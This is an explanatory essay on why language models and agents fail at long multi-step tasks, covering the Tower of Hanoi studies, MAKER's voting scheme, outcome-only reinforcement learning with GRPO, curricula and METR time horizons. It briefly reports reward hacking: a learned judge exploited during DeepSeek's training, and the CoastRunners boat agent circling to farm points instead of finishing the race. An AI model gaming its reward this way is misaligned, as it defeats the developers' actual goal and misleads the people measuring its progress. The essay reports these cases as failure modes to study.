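In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested thinking models on the Towers of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, but the models' success rate collapsed at around seven or eight. As the number of disks approached that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models could not reason in a general way beyond a certain complexity.

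Critics replied that a model can't list thousands of moves if its output is limited. Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens, so if a move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would not fit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in preliminary tests they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that Apple also included unsolvable versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat.

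In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They answered, correctly, that the collapse came much earlier than the output limit. A solution for eight disks has 255 moves, and the first error typically came around move 40. The programs show that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

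A small, steady error rate would also look like a collapse, so a collapse doesn't show that the models' reasoning failed. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if it had a 99% chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with ten disks, giving models the algorithm and asking for the first moves of the solution. The researchers labelled the disks in random order so a memorised solution would not work. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell in the way they expected if small random errors were accumulating.

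Some of Apple's results do not fit this pattern. Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks, but made its first error before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves of a solution that takes only 11, so length can't be the main difficulty there. Apple's suggested explanation is that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

### A million moves without an error

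In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the puzzle to test a different way of organising the work. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning.

MAKER starts a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and the following strategy:

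- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from that position. No call contains the history of earlier calls, so self-conditioning cannot occur. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

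That rate was about one in 1,000, so without further checks the chance of a million correct moves would be about 1 in 10^456. MAKER therefore samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other.

#### How the votes add up

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. A contest that the right answer wins with four votes to one has probability p⁴(1 − p) if the votes come in a particular order. If we swap right and wrong throughout, the wrong answer wins, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The right answer's win is therefore more likely by a factor of (p / (1 − p))³. The same holds for every contest that ends with a lead of three, so in general

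chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion contests. The next table gives the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Lead required | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no contest) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | practically 100% | 99% |

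Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of k = 3. A contest then needs k / (2p − 1) votes on average, which is just over three, since nearly every contest ends three to nil. The whole puzzle therefore needs about 3.15 million valid answers. One of the shortest answers in the run was 256 tokens long, so the total was probably more than 800 million tokens. The short program that models wrote for the 15-disk puzzle gets the moves with far less computation, so MAKER makes sense as a test of reliable execution rather than as a way to solve the puzzle.

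The cost grows only slightly faster than the task length. With an error rate of one in 1,000, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer. A billion-move task would therefore need a lead of four votes, compared with three for a million-move task, and would cost about 1,300 times as much.

By the researchers' formula, calls that made 100 moves each would cost only about 10% more in total than calls that made one move each, provided that accuracy did not fall as a call went on. Calls of 10,000 moves would cost about 22,000 times as much, because two answers would hardly ever agree. So a call can make more than one move, as long as it gets all of them right fairly often.

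#### Mistakes that repeat

The arithmetic assumes that votes are independent, but some moves were much harder for the model than others. At move 10,241, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one in many of its answers and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These answers wrote the resulting position in different ways, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer won after 18 votes. If a model is wrong more than half the time on some step and its wrong answers match, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

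To reduce such repeated errors, MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to around 10% among answers longer than about 700 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often become confused and circular. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting helped much less with the running sum. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over a Gemma3 model's answers for each total, without written reasoning, and the results improved only slightly. With two words per turn, the model was rarely right, so the right answer seldom had a majority. Pai and Xian used votes only for the arithmetic. When the model that carried the numbers between calls copied one wrongly, the run failed even if the arithmetic was correct. MAKER avoided this by including the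 new position in every vote.

### Why the division worked

MAKER was able to split the task into a million pieces only because the puzzle has unusual properties. A large program such as a compiler has few of them.

| What MAKER relied on | Towers of Hanoi | A large program |
|---|---|---|
| A known algorithm | The prompt gives a rule for every move | Someone has to find a design, and may have to change it |
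| A small, complete state | The position of 20 disks and the previous move | Many files, and the reasons for earlier decisions |
| Interchangeable steps | Every call makes one move from the same instructions | Steps differ, and the model may usually get some of them wrong |
| Answers that can be compared | One correct move, written in a fixed format | Many correct versions, which a simple count of votes would treat as different |
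| Free repetition | Nothing happens until the vote is over | Code can be tried on a copy, but some actions affect the outside world |

The known algorithm matters most, because the other properties depend on it. With it, the researchers knew in advance where to divide the task and what information each call needed. They could also work out the correct answers for a random sample of moves, measure the error rate and choose the number of votes before paying for the full run. In open-ended work, nobody has the correct answers beforehand, and a mistake in the plan affects every step. Voting on the steps can't correct that mistake, because every call follows the same plan.

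In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the model work out how to split up the task itself. Some calls to the model split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the smallest pieces. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. But multiplication has a well-known method and a single correct answer. The researchers leave open whether models can find such small, separate steps in important practical problems, or whether those steps always exist.

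## Training language-model agents from one final score

MAKER worked because the researchers could give the model a rule for every move. Most long jobs have no such rule, but developers can often check the finished result, and many train agents on that check alone. A coding agent, for example, may type commands into a terminal for thirty turns before hidden tests check the files it leaves behind. Training has to use the single score from those tests to improve what the agent does on all thirty turns.

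### One training step

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers adopted after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its 2025 reasoning model R1. One training step works as follows:

1. Give the model a task and let it make several separate attempts, say 16.
2. Score each finished attempt, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
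4. Adjust the model so that the actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Many versions also divide these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which here gives +1.73 and −0.58.

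For an attempt with advantage A and T actions, the adjustment is proportional to

A × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where g₁ is the change to the model that makes the first action more likely, g₂ the change for the second, and so on. A is the same for every action, so a decisive action gets exactly as much credit as a pointless one. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". Suppose a coding agent finds the right file, fixes the bug and then deletes the fix by mistake. Training discourages finding the file as strongly as deleting the fix, a problem that Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe for agents that search for information.

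The method can still work, because finding the right file happens more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training encourages it over many attempts. But longer attempts contain more irrelevant actions, which make each adjustment noisier. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise relative to the useful part of the adjustment in two simulated control tasks. When the number of actions increased from 5 to 200, this ratio grew about 41-fold for a pendulum and 28-fold for the running robot HalfCheetah, roughly in line with the 40-fold increase in length.

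*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns that the variance of final scores can grow exponentially with task length. This can't happen with a pass/fail score of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. But the chance of success can shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, and the useful part of each training update shrinks with it.

#### What the final score teaches

Training on the final score does not necessarily improve the individual steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a small model into the same situations before and after GRPO training and compared its next actions. The trained model did better in only 47% of situations in a programming task and 43% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

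But when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the trained model chose the better action about two-thirds of the time in both tasks. Starting from such mistakes, it completed the programming task in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 22.9% before training. The formula p^n assumes that a system never recovers, so it would leave out most of this improvement. Recovery takes extra turns, though, and the trained model lost much of its advantage when the researchers allowed only a few.

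### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all 16 attempts fail, each score equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens in

0.99^16 ≈ 85%

of groups. Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one success, so training encourages everything that happened in that attempt, including the accidents.

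Now suppose the task consists of ten independent subtasks, each with a 63% chance of success. The whole task again succeeds about 1% of the time, because 0.63^10 ≈ 0.0098. But if each subtask has its own score, more than 999 in 1,000 groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures on a given subtask.

The benefit is smaller if the agent can start a subtask only after completing the previous one. Only 1.6% of attempts then reach the tenth subtask, and in 78% of groups none do. The scores quickly help with the early subtasks, but they help with the later ones only once the agent reaches them more often.

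### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory gives another way to measure the difference. A result that succeeds with probability p carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at p = 50%. At 1%, failure is so predictable that each result carries only about 0.08 bits. Ten separate scores at 63% carry about 9.5 bits in total, almost 120 times as much from the same attempt.

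Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies this argument to leading language models. Ord estimates that each token offers about three bits of information for most of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A pass/fail score after 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes people about an hour and a half uses a million tokens of output. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would then offer roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

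Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and do not measure how much a model actually learns. Scores for partial success could provide more information. Information also varies in value, and knowing whether a program works is probably more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Reinforcement learning has also worked better than the calculation might suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how its author at first agreed with Ord's reasoning and was then puzzled by the method's growing success. One possible explanation is that pretraining already supplies most of what the model needs. Choosing the best of a million strategies that the model can already carry out takes only 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million.

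A fixed disadvantage in information per unit of computation increases the computation needed for training but does not necessarily make progress slow down. Progress would slow down only if the information per unit of computation kept falling. It does fall as tasks get longer, because an attempt that uses twice as many tokens still ends in a single pass or fail.

### Scoring the steps

The most direct remedy is to score intermediate steps, as milestone rewards did in Minecraft. For language models, these scores often come from a process reward model, a second model trained to rate each step.

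DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them. In its 2025 paper, the company explained that individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and people could not label steps on the necessary scale. A learned judge also led to reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the judge to prevent this required more computation and complicated training.

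The quality of the step scores matters a lot. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate exactly how good each move was, and training on these values kept performance steady even when the agent had few turns. They had no exact scores for BFCL, a test of using software functions, and two methods that estimate credit for individual steps did about as well there as plain GRPO.

#### A score that misses the goal

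Even an accurate step score can encourage the wrong behaviour. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to keep hitting them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was about 20% higher than the average human player's.

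The targets measured progress only as long as the boat followed the course. Similarly, scoring each web search could teach an agent to search without getting closer to an answer. *LexiHorizon* (2026) limits this risk by capping its bonus for using tools and giving it only if the final answer also earns a reward. But the agent then learns nothing from the bonus when every attempt in a group fails.

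### Estimating what an action contributed

A system can judge a step by estimating how much it changed the chance of success, rather than by whether it looks good. If the chance was 30% before an action and 60% afterwards, the action gets a credit of +0.3, even if a later mistake ruins the attempt. The boat's loop would earn no credit, because it ends where it began.

#### A learned value function

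PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes these estimates with a critic, a second network that learns a value function like those in OpenAI Five and Physical Intelligence's robot. The critic reduces noise, but its estimates can be consistently wrong, and collecting more attempts averages out only the noise, not those errors. The better method may therefore depend on how many attempts each training step uses.

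Wei and colleagues ran the strongest controlled comparison of GRPO and PPO, with more than 1,200 training runs in which each attempt received only a final reward. The table shows how many attempts per training step GRPO needed to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic.

| Actions per attempt | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 200 | 65,536 | Never; the methods tied at the largest size tested |

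As the task grew longer, GRPO needed many more attempts to match PPO. When PPO relied less on its critic, it still outperformed GRPO in the longest HalfCheetah task at the largest size tested.

The researchers also trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal, which took about 26 to 30 turns on average. With 128 or 512 attempts per step, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO. With 2,048 attempts, their scores differed by at most 0.6 points. One version of PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation than PPO.

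These terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critic also saw the grading tests and the target result, which were hidden from the agent and may not be available in other tasks. Only the pendulum and HalfCheetah experiments changed the task's length while keeping everything else the same.

#### Measuring the difference

In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured the change in the chance of success by rerunning the task from the middle. In their method, PROVER, a language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks a passage of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The system restores the situation just before the passage and continues from there eight times, then does the same from just after it. If two of the first eight continuations succeed and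 six of the second eight do, the passage earns 0.5 extra credit.

The researchers compared methods on household chores described in text, online shopping, and answering questions by searching. The table gives the average score across the three tests for two model sizes.

| Method | How it assigns credit | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equally to all actions | 54.1% | 60.1% |
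| GRPO with extra attempts | Equally to all actions | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | Compares actions taken in the same situation | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| SPO-tree | Branches attempts at fixed points | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| SPO-chain | Runs the task again from many points | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| CriticSearch | A language model judges each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | Runs the task again around one chosen passage | 59.4% | 64.4% |

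Extra attempts did not help GRPO, so additional practice alone can't explain PROVER's lead. More detailed credit did not always help either. With the smaller model, both SPO methods did worse than GRPO. PROVER and CriticSearch used the same language model as a judge, but PROVER checked the judge's suggestions against actual results. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times, which does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

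PROVER increased the amount of text that the 4-billion-parameter model generated in training by only 2% to 17%. But it works only in tasks where the system can restore an earlier situation. It also needs a successful attempt to examine, so it can't help when all 16 attempts in a group fail.

### Starting with short problems

A curriculum deals with the lack of successes by starting with tasks the model can already do some of the time and gradually making them longer. In the example with ten subtasks, suppose the agent practises the first until it succeeds 95% of the time, then practises the first two together, and so on. When it begins the tenth stage, its chance of completing everything is

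0.95^9 × 0.63 ≈ 40%.

At 40%, practically every group of 16 contains both successes and failures. The agent never has to start from 1%.

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds such a curriculum from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, by linking the problems so that each answer determines a number in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings of $10 are used to set the price of a wallet at $100. The buyer needs another $5, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone sends to two friends twice a week. The model has to work out how many pages that makes in a year, and training checks only this final answer, 1,040.

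The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five. They compared it with models trained with the same amount of computation on only single problems, only chains of five, or a random mixture of lengths.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
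| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Random mixture | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 69% of the pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. Carrying an answer from one problem to the next was evidently a separate difficulty, and training on single problems barely reduced it. The curriculum helped much more, but the trained model still solved only 10% of the five-problem chains. Given its accuracy on single problems, it would have solved about 47% if its errors were independent.

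Motwani and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of learning, the number of attempts per step needed for direct training on long chains grows exponentially with length. With a curriculum, the number grows only in proportion to length, as it does when every step is scored separately. The proof assumes that each position in the chain requires a separate skill and that the model does not forget what it has learned.

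#### Does the skill transfer?

The curriculum improved some skills beyond those it trained, although Ord suspected that reinforcement learning on long tasks would improve little else. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, it raised the model's accuracy from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3 of the 30 problems. Training on single problems raised accuracy to 6.9%. On logic puzzles, the curriculum raised accuracy from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%.

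Gains were smaller on two tests of how well the model uses very long texts, at about three percentage points each. Accuracy fell by about one point in geometry and in the Game of Life, where the model predicts how a pattern of cells changes. This is evidence of some transfer, but it comes from one small model that was weak at many of these tasks to begin with.

#### Longer attempts

Any number of problems can be chained together, but many real tasks do not divide neatly into separate problems. Developers can instead lengthen the attempt by allowing the agent more turns as it improves. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for an agent that researches questions online, gradually raising the limit to 75 turns. An agent that has not yet learned to search well mostly keeps failing when given extra turns.

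The best limit on turns depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed limit of 50 turns helped agents that worked across several apps, but on BFCL it made training unstable and results worse. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, which includes reading the paper, writing the code and running experiments. Performance rose steadily during training, and versions trained with longer horizons did better. A language model graded the work against a list of criteria, so training did not depend only on whether the whole reproduction succeeded.

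## Software tasks measured in human working time

METR's time horizon is expressed in the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. By this measure, the software tasks that agents can complete have become much longer in a few years. Why agents fail more often at longer tasks is harder to explain, because a task that takes a person a day usually differs from a ten-minute task in more than length.

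### How METR finds a time horizon

The suite METR used until autumn 2026 contained 228 tasks in 79 families, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. METR works out a model's time horizon as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average out at two hours.
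2. An agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools. A program scores each attempt, and reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. The points where the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's time horizons at those success rates.

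The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human working time, p the chance of success, and α and β are numbers fitted to each model. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and every doubling of t multiplies the odds by the same factor.

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine the logistic curve relating success to task length. Its slope, β, is about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

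| Human working time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 69 minutes | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 0.32 to 1 | 24% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should still complete about one in four tasks that are four times as long as its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but it is reliable only on tasks much shorter than that horizon.

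A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks that can differ widely in difficulty for the model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR leaves out batches of independent problems, so a typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The long tasks therefore contain dependent steps, although METR doesn't count those steps.

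### From a few minutes to more than a working day

METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in its January 2026 revision of its measurements. This ninetyfold increase amounts to a doubling about every five months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. That fits the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, in which training improved recovery from errors more than it improved ordinary steps.

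The estimates for individual models are uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate, or about 12 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks. METR needs enough tasks that a model often fails in order to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and it had few that were long enough. It had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the longest horizons on the chart depend partly on experts' estimates of how long the work would take.

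METR's curve also has a problem with short tasks, because it assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of this range, so some of the early growth in horizons required comparatively little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

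*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

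### Does every minute carry the same risk?

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, in which each further minute of human working time adds the same risk of failure. This is the formula p^n again, with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h).

A task twice as long as h then succeeds a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth of the time. Like a radioactive substance, the agent has a half-life. The model also predicts the 80% horizon:

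t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

We can compare this prediction with the pairs of horizons METR published in 2025. The figures for Opus 4.5 are METR's first estimates, before the January revision.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

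The prediction is too high for all three models, and more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 may be noise. METR fits a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian predicted held-out results better on eleven of twelve measures when they gave every model the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

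Differences in difficulty between tasks can explain why the real 80% horizons are shorter. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model well and have a half-life of ten hours, while the other half suit it badly and have a half-life of 40 minutes. Within each group, the risk of failure is the same in every minute.

| Human working time | Well-suited tasks | Badly suited tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
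| 27 minutes | 97% | 63% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 13% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.02% | 29% |

The model has a 50% horizon of two hours, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 39 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes, because the tasks the model is badly suited to lower its average success rate even when tasks are short. At eight hours, the formula predicts 6% success, but the model achieves 29% because it continues to do well on the other tasks.

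The same mixture makes the risk of failure appear to fall during a task. If the agent starts many long tasks of both kinds, 36% of its runs fail in the first hour, 23% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 14% of those still left fail in the third. The rate falls without the agent becoming more careful, because most runs on badly suited tasks fail early and the surviving runs are increasingly on tasks it does well.

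*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay based on experience at METR, reports that METR has seen a falling failure rate in practice. The essay therefore cautions against assuming that the rate is constant or that human time is proportional to the agent's steps. But, in line with Zhao's proof, the rate can fall across the whole suite even if it is constant within each task. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks of about two hours and never solved another third, which suggests that differences between tasks matter a great deal.

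The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. For GPT-5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while the logistic curve gives about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

The most familiar explanation is that mistakes accumulate. More steps give an agent more chances to go wrong, and earlier errors in its history can make new ones more likely, as they did in the running sums. Both effects probably contribute, but neither easily explains why the same model can complete much longer tasks in one field than in another.

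In March 2026, researchers tested this difference directly by running ten models on 396 tasks in three fields and four ranges of duration, for a total of 23,392 attempts. In software engineering, the score for how well performance held up fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71, so duration alone did not cause the decline in software engineering. One possible reason is that the parts of a long document job depend less on one another than the parts of a program, where an error in the data format can affect everything built on it.

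Agents may also lose track of information as a task goes on. If that were the main problem, giving them a memory should help, but in the March tests the added memory systems made all ten models worse on long tasks. This is strong evidence against those particular systems but weaker evidence against the explanation, because a memory can supply irrelevant or misleading notes, much as a plain list of past instructions confused the kitchen robot. Chen and colleagues found repeatedly in the work they surveyed that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, the software around the model. They consider it an open problem to measure how much of an agent's ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

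Planning matters more when an agent has hours to work. A short function needs hardly any plan, but getting the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment means deciding which runs should get the remaining time and computing power. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* notes that models often misjudge how long their own work takes and tend to persist with a failing approach. In the March results, the strongest models had the highest rates of what the researchers called meltdown, up to 19%, because they attempted ambitious strategies that sometimes spiralled out of control.

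Long tasks may also require rarer knowledge. Many of METR's long tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that call for experience in the field. According to the essay, missing expertise is unlikely to explain METR's own results, since models know a lot about these subjects, but it is a more plausible explanation for the difficulty of large projects elsewhere.

The need for judgement may also make long tasks hard. A ten-line function is easy to check for correctness, but larger software also has to be well designed and easy to maintain, and tests rarely measure those qualities. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result shows that length caused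 the poor performance, since scoring an argument needn't take long.

Training could cause several of these weaknesses. Short tasks take less work to create, and a developer can run many of them with the resources needed for one long task, so models have probably practised far more on short tasks. Reinforcement learning is also easier where a program can check the result. Too little practice on long tasks could explain how poor planning, poor judgement or an inability to recover arose, so it is compatible with those explanations.

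Identifying which weakness ended a run requires examining the run itself. In April 2026, researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents in four fields and used a language model to identify the causes of failure from the records. They checked its labels with kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.61, and the language model agreed with human labels at 0.84. The method makes it practical to compare thousands of failures, but the score of 0.61 between annotators shows that people often disagree about why an agent failed.

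Even a correct label doesn't show what would have happened in a shorter task. To find out, researchers would have to vary a task's length while keeping its subject, clarity and individual steps the same. Sinha and colleagues could do this with running sums, but METR's long and short tasks differ in all three.

### Clean tests and ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two-hour job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends there, but the horizons differed widely. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

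The people METR times are also new to each project, unlike the employees who would normally do the work. They are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but a regular member of the team might need much less time. METR acknowledges this and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria that a program can check, while ordinary work involves other people and vague goals. METR's own studies support this objection. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores.

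Newer models have not closed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general AI capability.

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help.

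| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected success rates more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. By his calculation, which extrapolates from models' scores on Epoch's index, the METR trend predicts a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The last 80% horizon he gives from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which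 is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than forecast, but this depends heavily on the success rate. We can fit METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, using task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
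| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

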